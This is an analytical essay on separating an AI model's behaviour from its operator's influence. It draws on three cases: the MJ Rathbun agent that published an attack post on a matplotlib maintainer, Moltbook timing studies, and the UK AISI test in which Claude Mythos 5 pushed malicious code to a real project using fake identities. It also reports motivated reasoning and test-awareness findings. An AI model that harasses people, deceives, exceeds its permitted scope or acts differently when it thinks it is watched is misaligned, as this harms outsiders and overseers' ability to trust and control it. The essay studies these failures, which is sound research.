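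It is also unclear who altered them. Shambaugh thinks a person wrote the lines with mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and a reference to the "1st ammendment". Other lines read to him like AI prose. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed, and suggested that the agent had picked things up on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where it had spent time early on.

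Shambaugh uses the free-speech line as evidence for both views, because the misspelling suggests a human author and the operator's ignorance suggests the agent wrote it. The misspelling seems to be the stronger evidence. Language models seldom misspell common words unprompted, though one could have copied the mistake from something it had read. The file's edit history might show who wrote the line. Shambaugh had asked for it before the operator came forward, but the operator released only one version. OpenClaw stores its data on the user's own machine, with no central server, so the operator may have the only copy of the history.

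### Who wrote the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, and a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it. He leaves a 5% chance that there was no agent, and that a person wrote the posts or got them from a chatbot. These are one person's estimates, and much of the evidence he lists helps show either whether there was an agent or whether the operator ordered or approved the post, but not both.

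The easiest explanation to discount is that a person was posing as an agent. The account was active for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening until Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours in. It published posts of about a thousand words back to back, too quickly for anyone to have researched and written them by hand. The posts had the usual marks of machine-written text, whereas the operator's statement rambled and contained spelling mistakes. The explanation has some support, since nothing like this attack had happened before and people were known to pose as agents on Moltbook. A person using a chatbot could also have produced the posts fast enough, but would have struggled to stay active for 59 hours.

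None of this rules out the operator's involvement. An agent on a timer would have produced the same 59 hours of activity even if somebody had sent it a message in the eighth hour. The style of the post indicates that a model wrote it, but not whose idea it was. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, thought the agent was autonomous enough to have answered the refusal with a link to its own post. He also observed, in a remark that Longterm Wiki quotes, that it is "trivial" to prompt a bot to behave this way while staying in full control. Statistical tests for human prompting need a long run of posts, so they can't determine whether a person prompted this one.

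Shambaugh has to rely on the operator's denial, the agent's muddled comment and his own inferences about motives to rule out a hidden instruction. Nobody had much reason to expect that a quarrel over a minor speed improvement would become famous. The agent apologised and attacked no one else, which would be odd if a troll were directing it. The attack stayed online after the apology, and Shambaugh takes this as a sign that no operator was around, but the evidence is weak because an operator who was enjoying the attention might also have left it up.

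The case that the operator directed the agent is that they could have sent instructions at any point in those 59 hours and made up the persona file afterwards. They also waited six days to speak, and nobody can check who they are. Soon after the story spread, somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists did this. His ranking of the explanations seems right, but his confidence that the operator gave no order is harder to justify, because the operator holds the records that could confirm it.

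Within the 75%, Shambaugh considers two versions: either the operator wrote the combative file more or less as published, or the file drifted as the agent rewrote it. He thinks the truth probably lies between them, with the operator writing a few lines, the agent making some edits, and the operator only loosely checking the result.

Who is to blame depends on which explanation is true. If the operator ordered the attack, they meant to hurt someone and used the agent to do it quickly. If they wrote the combative file and then left the agent unsupervised, they were careless, because they could have foreseen some kind of trouble, if not this particular post. If the agent wrote the worst lines of the file itself, the operator is less directly responsible but still at fault for connecting it to Moltbook and not checking its changes. Some of the criticism would then also apply to OpenClaw's developers,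 who tell the agent in their standard file, "This file is yours to evolve". If there was no agent, a person wrote an abusive blog post, and we can learn little from the case about automated agents.

Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy hardly matters to the public, because harassment has become easy and hard to trace either way. That describes the danger fairly, but the remedy depends on whether somebody ordered the attack. A model can refuse an order to harass somebody, but preventing an attack that nobody ordered requires other protection, such as having a human approve an agent's posts about named people before they are published.

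The operator's responsibility for what happened next does not depend on these odds. By their own account, the agent told them about the reaction to its post. They could have deleted the post and stopped the agent, but they let it run for six days and have not explained why.

### An operator without a name

After Schneier (2026) drew attention to the case in *Malicious AI*, a reader, Daniel Feenberg, replied that an AI can no more take responsibility than a typewriter can, and that the human should bear any blame. The comparison works for blame but explains the causes poorly, because the agent looked up a stranger's work history, which a typewriter cannot do. It also leaves open what to do when nobody knows who the human is.

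The agent made its own argument against blaming the operator. In the comment about its instructions, it wrote that a boss can discipline or fire an employee, but an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. This is wrong, because the operator could have taken away its accounts, required approval before it published anything, or switched it off.

That same week, an Ars Technica article about the attack attributed to Shambaugh several sentences he had never written. Benj Edwards, one of the reporters, said he had been ill and rushing, and had used ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog as direct quotation. Software had now produced falsehoods about Shambaugh twice in three days. The site withdrew the article and apologised. Shambaugh thinks accountability worked in this case, because readers knew whom to be angry with and the publication had a reputation to protect.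 By contrast, MJ Rathbun's operator could abandon the agent and its accounts and lose nothing.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use the incident to argue that some arrangements of people and technology make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. They define accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to others who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. They used a review of earlier research and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that prevent accountability. They then examined OpenClaw's documentation, a security analysis and Shambaugh's report, and found 17 of the conditions, including a supply chain of framework developers, model companies and plugin authors, and a licence that disclaims liability.

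Nguyen and colleagues argue that the case reverses the usual problem of humanlike machines. Earlier writers had worried that people would blame a machine even though they knew who ran it. Here the agent was the only visible actor, so in their view observers could attribute the action only to it. They also say the agent's identity passed for human.

Both points go too far. The agent's website disclosed that it was an AI agent, which is why Shambaugh turned it down. He and Hoffmann also referred from the start to whoever was running it, so they could hold the operator responsible without knowing their name. But they had no one to question. The claim fits casual readers better. In the follow-up post archived as AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. These came mostly from places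 that linked straight to its blog, where readers saw an author with a grievance and no sign of an operator.

The operator's statement repaired some of this by offering an explanation and a conditional apology. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped posting on GitHub. But the operator could not be made to hand over the file's history or answer further questions, and faced no consequences under their own name.

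Shambaugh had invited the operator to contact him anonymously, and when he found clues to the operator's location, he kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. That was decent of him, and the operator's wish to stay hidden is understandable given how angry people were. Hagerman's lasting username showed that accountability does not strictly require a real name. Shambaugh now wants rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator and require platforms to enforce this. Such rules could keep the operator's name from the public, as long as someone with the power to act on a complaint knew it.

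### What the operator's intentions leave out

The incident supports Geiger and Halfaker's advice to study the operator along with the program. Someone who examined only the language model would not learn why the agent had a blog, why its tone was so combative or why nobody reviewed the post before it was published. The operator's instructions, the persona file and the messages telling the agent not to ask explain these things.

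If the denial is true, though, the operator did not choose Shambaugh or any of what the agent wrote about him. Addbot's edits followed from a plan that Shoreland had published in advance. By contrast, someone who read MJ Rathbun's persona file beforehand might well have predicted rudeness, but could not have predicted this post. To explain why the agent picked Shambaugh, a researcher has to trace what it did. It found an open task at matplotlib, Shambaugh was the maintainer who closed its submission, and it then searched his record for something to use against him.

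The theme of the post is harder to explain. The persona file contained nothing about prejudice against AI, yet the agent treated a routine refusal as discrimination. It may have drawn on the many complaints about unfair moderators in its training data, or on what it had read on Moltbook. Testing either idea would require access to the model and the agent's logs, and asking more about what the operator wanted would not help.

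The operator's absence explains the incident better than their aims do. Hoffmann had asked only that whoever ran an agent review the code it wrote. An operator who had done so would probably have noticed that the task was meant for beginners, and the agent would have had no refusal to respond to.

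## Moltbook: measuring how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its owner

Moltbook, the social network where MJ Rathbun may have picked up some of its combative instructions, opened on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities, but only AI agents may take part. People are "welcome to observe", according to the homepage shown in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). To add an agent, a person sets it up, usually with OpenClaw, and links it to an account on X. Studies of Moltbook generally call this operator the agent's owner.

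*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. Some wrote about being conscious, some founded a religion of crustaceans called Crustafarianism, and others declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity". The security firm Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database open, which let people post as any agent. Wiz also found that the claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of about 88 agents each. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

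The ratio of 88 to 1 counts registered agents, most of which had never posted. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected Moltbook's posts on 2 February and found that only 20,894 of about 1.6 million agents had written any. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) later found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, all but eight of them to a single agent. One person can hold several X accounts, so some owners may have run more agents than these counts show. But most of the agents that posted probably did not belong to owners with large numbers of agents, so it makes sense to ask how much of each agent's behaviour came from its owner.

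### Reading the gaps between posts

Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to answer this from timestamps. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule called a heartbeat, work through a list of tasks in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, then go dormant until the next heartbeat. Moltbook originally instructed agents to check the site every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, and an owner who tells it to post at other times will make those intervals less regular.

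Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. Li excluded comments because agents can also comment when another agent mentions them, and included only accounts with at least five posts, which give four gaps.

Suppose the gaps between an account's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. Their mean is 4, and they differ from it by 0, 0, 1 and −1. The average squared difference is 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.71 and the coefficient of variation is about 0.18. A second account has gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. The mean is again 4, but the standard deviation is about 5.78 and the coefficient is about 1.44. Both accounts post equally often, but only the second looks as though a person kept intervening.

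Li read a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous operation and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of 55,932 accounts active in the first two weeks, 9,838 had enough posts to score. Among these, 15.3% were below 0.5, 54.8% were above 1.0 and 29.9% fell between.

Li then took six stories that had made Moltbook famous and searched for the first post or comment to contain keywords from each. The study also compared how common each topic was before and after a shutdown in early February.

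| Story | Timing of the account that posted first | Fall in the topic's share after the shutdown | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | In between (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
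| Agents writing about "my human" | No score | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook's instructions |
| A secret language | No score | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Four accounts also wrote 32% of the comments Li collected from the first ten days, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script, although their comments were more varied than average, which is evidence against a single operator. Someone evidently set out to flood the site, but the sign of this was precise timing, whereas Li's main measure treats irregularity as the sign of a person.

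### What uneven timing can show

Regular gaps between posts over many days are good evidence that a timer is running. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) accepts this but argues that irregular gaps do not prove that a human stepped in. An agent may wake early because another agent mentioned it, or try again after reaching a usage limit. It may stop posting because its owner's laptop shut down. It can also wake on time and decide not to post.

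If an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts will tend towards √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time will therefore score about 0.71 and fall in Li's middle group, even though nobody has prompted it.

Moltbook also changed the schedule during the two weeks that Li studied. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the site's instructions and found that the recommended interval between checks went from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every check, for two days on the old schedule and two days on the new one, would have a coefficient of about 1.24. Li counts that as human influence, even though the agent would have followed the site's instructions exactly.

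Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient for the 100 busiest agents still running in March and classed 99 of them as irregular, using a cutoff of 0.7. The busiest agent had performed 58,995 actions with a typical gap of 0.012 seconds, so a person was clearly not typing them. This shows that a fully automated account can have very uneven timing, but it does not directly test Li's results, because Li excluded comments.

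The evidence about the six stories is also weak. Only four of the first posters had a timing score, and none was in the regular group. But that group contained just 15.3% of scored accounts, so four accounts picked at random would all fall outside it about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The declines after the shutdown are hard to interpret too. "My human" became almost four times rarer, yet Li attributes that phrase to the site's instructions. Topics can also fade because the novelty wears off or because spam crowds them out.

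Li describes one of the six first posts, the one about consciousness, as a discussion of error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and considers it consistent with careful human composition. An agent called Dominus appears to have written it, since Lewis cites a post by Dominus titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". That same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, too quickly for a human to have typed it. Its owner could still have told it to discuss consciousness, and the speed and irregularity of its posts cannot show whether that happened.

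### The shutdown as a test

Li looked for independent evidence that the timing measure worked. If people were prompting the irregular accounts, those accounts might post more advertising, for example, or belong to owners with throwaway X accounts. But neither content nor ownership was associated with timing (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for both). Li interprets this as evidence that the signals reflect different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, but the validation then depends almost entirely on the shutdown, as Li acknowledges.

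After Wiz's discovery, Moltbook went offline, for 44 hours according to Li, and reset every agent's access. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened on 3 February, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that agents under human direction returned first. The 36.9% does not match the 54.8% that Li reports elsewhere for all scored accounts, but 87.7% is much higher than either figure.

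However, every agent needed a human to reconnect it, including agents that had never received a prompt. An early return therefore shows that the owner was paying attention that day, but not that the owner told the agent what to post, or told it to post at all. Attentive owners may well prompt their agents more often, but the shutdown cannot establish this.

The shutdown may even have created the irregularity. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but does not mention removing the gap left by the shutdown. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with ten such gaps before the shutdown, ten after it and one 44-hour gap between them, would have a coefficient of 1.44, the same as the erratic account in the earlier example. Accounts that posted before the shutdown and quickly resumed would therefore tend to look irregular, whether or not anyone was prompting them.

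Li's account of the restart is also inconsistent. In one passage, Li says the human-directed agents returned first. In another, Li says scheduled agents resumed before human operators did, to explain why the share of regular accounts jumped to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. The start and end times given for the shutdown are about 68 hours apart, not 44, and Lewis quotes posts from 1 and 2 February, when the site was supposedly closed. Li finished the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

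People probably staged much of what made the headlines. Stewart's work on the screenshots is more direct evidence of this than the timing is. Human involvement is also common in ordinary use of the same framework. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), whose researchers ran their own OpenClaw agents, reports that most apparently autonomous actions still involved a person, who might notice a failure, restart a job or trigger a heartbeat by hand. A person who triggers a heartbeat decides when the agent acts but may have no say in what it writes.

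### Prompting an agent and configuring it

Prompting an agent means telling it to do something now, while configuring it means deciding in advance how it will behave when nobody is there, by choosing the model, writing the persona file, setting the schedule and granting access to tools and documents. Uneven timing is at best evidence of prompting. It reveals little about configuration, because an agent can follow very detailed instructions and still keep to its schedule.

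In Li's method, "autonomous" means only that nobody prompted the agent at that moment. An owner's words may still be affecting an unprompted post, as MJ Rathbun's persona file showed. Suppose an owner writes in the persona file that the agent is the prophet of a lobster religion and must recruit followers, then leaves it alone. The agent preaches every four hours, so the method classifies it as autonomous. If another owner writes no persona and occasionally types "post something", the method classifies that agent as human-influenced, even though it chose its own subject.

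*When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that a Moltbook agent is more like a "programmable persona" than an independent actor, because its owner determines what it believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. This overstates owners' control. The paper says that some owners may leave their agents a lot of latitude. Agents can also edit their persona files, as MJ Rathbun could, and Lewis points out that a stranger's malicious message can lead them to do so.

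Moltbook also configures the agents. Each time an agent checks in, it downloads a list of steps from the site's server and works through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues treated changes to the site's instructions as natural experiments. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step on the list. An unprompted agent's behaviour may therefore come more from the site than from its owner.

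### Studying the agents as a population

Most later studies leave out the owners and treat Moltbook's agents as a population, much as Tsvetkova and colleagues had treated Wikipedia's bots. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 agents for a month. They report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post, and conclude that agents respond to social rewards as people do. But an owner who notices the upvotes might tell the agent to post more, so this explanation could be wrong even if the pattern is real, as with reverts between Wikipedia's bots.

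Feng and colleagues also tested whether agents wrote about the interests in their profiles. They set a similarity threshold that 5% of random profile-post pairs would pass, and only 5.8% of the agents' actual posts passed it. They contrast this with humans, who tend to stick to their interests. However, a profile is a short public description, and *Behind the Prompt* (2026) notes that outside observers cannot see the prompts that configure each agent. An agent whose posts don't match its profile may still be following its persona file closely.

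Population studies can sometimes detect owners' influence on agents as a group. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people triggered many of the posts. But Luo and colleagues found that posts in the first week were spread almost evenly around the clock, with 27% between midnight and 8 a.m. Eastern time, compared with the 33% expected from an even spread. Even a clear daytime peak would not prove that people triggered the posts, because some agents run on computers that their owners switch off at night.

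For other questions, it hardly matters whether an owner prompted a post. Brach and colleagues studied how learning from Moltbook's text might affect future language models. When they trained an existing model on it, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 0.37 to 0.19. The same amount of Reddit text lowered the score almost as much, so the agents' writing was not unusually harmful. The model would have learned the same things from the Moltbook text whether the agents had written it unprompted or on request.

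The same is true of whether Moltbook works as a community. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, which is true of the site whoever was responsible for that behaviour. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) states that it did not check that every account was non-human, so it limits its conclusions to the text and does not claim to compare humans with machines.

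### Studying each agent with its owner

Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents to their owners' X accounts and compared the agents' writing with the owners' on 43 features, including topics, moral vocabulary, mood and style. Of these features, 37 were correlated between agent and owner. For example, owners who often wrote about cryptocurrency tended to have agents that did too. When the researchers paired agents with random owners instead, the resemblance largely disappeared.

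The correlations were weak. The highest was 0.17, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation between agents. The true resemblance may be stronger, because the researchers had at most ten posts from each owner, and small samples weaken correlations. The researchers also cite earlier work in which the same person's style on two platforms correlated at about 0.10 to 0.15.

Luo and colleagues then used Li's measure to check whether owners who wrote or prompted the posts themselves could explain the result. After they removed 2,142 agents with coefficients above 1.0, 32 of the 37 correlations were still significant. This support is weaker than it seems, because the typical agent in the sample had written only two posts, too few to tell from their timing whether its owner was prompting it, so many prompted agents could have remained.

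The researchers suggest that agents pick up their owners' habits while working with them on other tasks. As evidence, they found that 33 of the correlations held among agents with no public profile text. But a persona file that the owner wrote in their own style could have the same effect, and the researchers could not see those files. They also found that about a third of the agents revealed personal information about their owners, in some cases about health or money, that did not appear in the agents' public profiles. Few owners are likely to have asked for that, which suggests that owners also influence their agents in ways other than prompting or deliberate configuration.

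Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded, by contrast, that an owner's identity has no measurable effect on the agent's behaviour. They compared owners' profiles with agents' profiles, which shared only 1.9% of their words. Owners called themselves founders and engineers, while agents called themselves helpful assistants. Such short descriptions can reveal little of an owner's influence, so the comparison of owners' and agents' posts is the better test.

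In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 agent owners and surveyed 53. They had found that agents' writing tended to become more repetitive over the weeks, and wanted to know why some agents kept producing varied material. The owners of more varied agents did not step in much more often. Of these owners, 69% made changes at least weekly, compared with 61% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

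Owners differed more in what they changed. Among those who had altered their agent's set-up, 39% of owners with more varied agents had most recently changed model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6% of the rest. One owner talked with his agent at length about books that had influenced him, and said he had given it "a library card". Another started his agent on food affordability, then broadened its topic to finance when it kept responding to the same things. By contrast, the owner of a more repetitive agent said he hardly cared what it wrote as long as it earned upvotes and nobody flagged it as spam.

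These are small groups of volunteers describing their own habits, and the survey covered only agents that stood out on the site. Still, the answers suggest that how often an owner intervenes matters less than the material the owner supplies. Timing might partly reveal how often owners intervene, but neither timestamps nor the agents' posts alone could have shown that the material matters more.

The researchers in these studies could not change an owner's instructions and observe the result. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that came close to this. Its researchers put their own agents on Moltbook, gave them all the same HEARTBEAT.md file and varied their personalities, models and safety rules. As the owners, they knew every instruction. But when agents hit usage limits, the researchers restarted some sessions by hand, occasionally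 at a different pace. On Li's measure, that alone could have made an unprompted agent look as though somebody was telling it what to say.

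## The UK AI Security Institute test of July 2026: separating the model from its setting

In July 2026 an AI agent attacked a real software project during a government test. Afterwards, the testers and the company that trained the model reran the episode with different information and with other models in place of the original, which most of the Moltbook researchers could not do. Their results make the strongest case for treating the model as a unit of its own.

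### An attack during a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. In its tests, an agent is asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond that network. The agent submitted malicious code to an unrelated public open-source project, then used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

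AISI was the operator in this case. To measure the most each model could do, it left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. In some runs, its instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution.

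AISI accepted that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". But it also pointed to the agent's persistence, and noted that some agents acted this way even with correct instructions. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) added alignment failures as a contributing cause, meaning the model did not reliably act as intended or respect the limits it was given. AISI still held that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves.

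According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic also said that failures in both the security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company judged the overreach somewhat less severe than in another Mythos 5 incident, because the agent had tried permitted methods first and the faulty instructions had made success nearly impossible. Neither body puts a figure on how much each cause contributed, and such a figure may not exist.

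### Replacing one part at a time

If researchers change the model but keep the people and the setting the same, any consistent difference in behaviour comes from the model. They can also find the effect of the setting by changing it and keeping the model the same. The first comparison shows only how the models behave in that setting, and the second shows only how the setting affects that model.

The original test was already a rough comparison of seven models, which AISI ran a total of 122 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The same team set up the test for all seven, so its choices alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

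The comparison is rough because AISI used two simulated networks and included the faulty instructions in only some runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with those instructions, the agent tried to attack the forbidden route. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind.

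In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which its models had acted against real systems during cyber tests. It searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. One outside partner had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had connected the agents to the internet although their instructions said they were offline. This pattern suggests the setting mattered a great deal. It is weaker evidence about the models' restraint, because an agent without a working connection cannot harm outsiders whatever it attempts.

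### Telling the agent that the target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the agent was on the live internet and that its actions would affect real people. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. A simulator with no internet connection answered the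 agent's commands, so nothing reached a real person.

The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays that included every clarification. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people. Missing information therefore can't explain the behaviour.

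The researchers then added a section that declared the maintainers out of scope and told the agent not to attack them. Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 replays, which AISI found concerning. The other 22 are equally important for separating the model from its setting, because one short section cut the rate from 100% to 12%. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but even 31% would be a large drop. AISI had not prohibited such attacks in July, and had not thought it necessary to do so for models with alignment training.

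Anthropic's own replays from the middle of the attack onwards agree with AISI's, which also started with the attack under way. Bot Mutiny reports that the agent stopped by itself in 2% of these Anthropic replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. The same kind of information had a much larger effect at early points in the run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from those points, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. Anthropic suggests that the agent had built up a kind of "momentum" by the later points.

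An agent's notes and earlier reasoning are part of the setting for its next step, but the model wrote them, which makes the line between model and setting harder to draw. Anthropic's most effective edit changed the model's reasoning, which operators ordinarily cannot do.

### Putting other models in the same place

Järviniemi and colleagues also let other models continue from the edited summary. Across ten models, the agent continued the attack or prepared for one in 42% of the 2,250 replays. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never did. Most of the others sometimes did, even though they said when asked that real people would be harmed. These models were working from notes that Mythos 5 had begun, which may have made them more likely to continue.

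A larger evaluation used 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, so its findings did not depend on one incident. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the evaluation recorded whether the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
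| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Attack rates of 60% and 0% in the same 100 scenarios are hard to explain without differences between the models. But the two 0% rates probably shouldn't be read the same way. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so its rate could rise in an easier setting, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking was out of bounds. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

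When the researchers put each model in the same situation and asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they compared. It argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued, circularly, that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a fair exercise would never require an attack on one. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and they doubt that it reflects a lack of ability because less capable Anthropic models did it less.

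### Models that recognise a test

The newer Anthropic models behaved far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues are less sure, because the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test may behave differently in actual use.

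Conversely, GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. It stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it may have attacked because it had concluded that nobody could be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still count such attacks as evidence of an alignment failure, since the agent had no permission for them, and Mythos 5 had wrongly called its real targets simulated.

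Both problems weaken the substitution. The researchers held the scenarios fixed, but the fact that they were tests may have affected some models more than others, and this effect would be absent from ordinary use. The size of the effect is also unknown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares Anthropic's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic gave little indication of how this changed the latest model's behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to vary how much a scenario resembles a test and see whether the gap between the models remains.

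### An invented example

Suppose models A and B each work for a careful operator and a careless one. The invented figures below give the share of runs that end in harm.

| Invented harm rates | Careful operator | Careless operator |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 2% |
| Model B | 2% | 40% |

Replacing model A with model B adds one percentage point under the careful operator and 38 under the careless one. Replacing the careful operator with the careless one adds one point with model A and 38 with model B. The size of each effect therefore depends on the other factor.

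The rate is 1% with A and the careful operator, and 40% with B and the careless one. Switching from A to B adds one point on its own, and so does carelessness, which together would bring the rate to 3%. The other 37 points appear only when B is combined with the careless operator. Multiplying the effects doesn't explain the 40% either, because each change on its own doubles the rate, and two doublings of 1% give only 4%.

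Dividing the 37 points between the operator and the model requires a convention. Changing the operator first and the model second assigns one point to the operator and 38 to the model. Reversing the order swaps these figures. Averaging over both orders, a rule that game theorists call the Shapley value, gives 19.5 points to each. This equal split follows from the rule and the symmetry of the table, and adds no information about how B or the careless operator causes harm.

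The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point about genes and environment in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). An observer can count each person's share of a wall when two people lay bricks side by side, but not when one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. Lewontin criticised a statistical method that divides the variation in a trait between genes and environment, because the resulting shares hold only for the mixture of genes and environments studied. The same limit applies to models and operators. If all operators are careless, every difference in harm rates comes from the choice of model. If everyone uses B, every difference comes from the operators, though B is the same program in both cases.

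Lewontin preferred to record what each genotype does in each environment. The equivalent for agents is to publish the full table of harm rates. That table is enough for prevention, since replacing either B or the careless operator lowers the rate to 2%, and a regulator can choose whichever change is easier. Deciding who or what is to blame requires more than harm rates.

Published results for Mythos 5.1 suggest that real models can show a similar pattern. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted an attack well over a hundred times as often as Mythos 5.1. In a separate Anthropic assessment that eWeek describes, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulated runs, less than three times the rate of about 30% for Mythos 5.1. The two assessments counted different things, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they still give reason not to quote either ratio as the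 difference between the models.

### When to study the model by itself

People rarely had reason to move a Wikipedia bot's code from one operator to another, except where they shared a framework such as pywikibot. But many unrelated operators use the same company's language model, and MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models within a single project. Because people routinely replace the model, it is worth studying separately, as the machine behaviour programme proposed. Somebody choosing a model needs to know how it will affect behaviour in a setting that does not exist yet.

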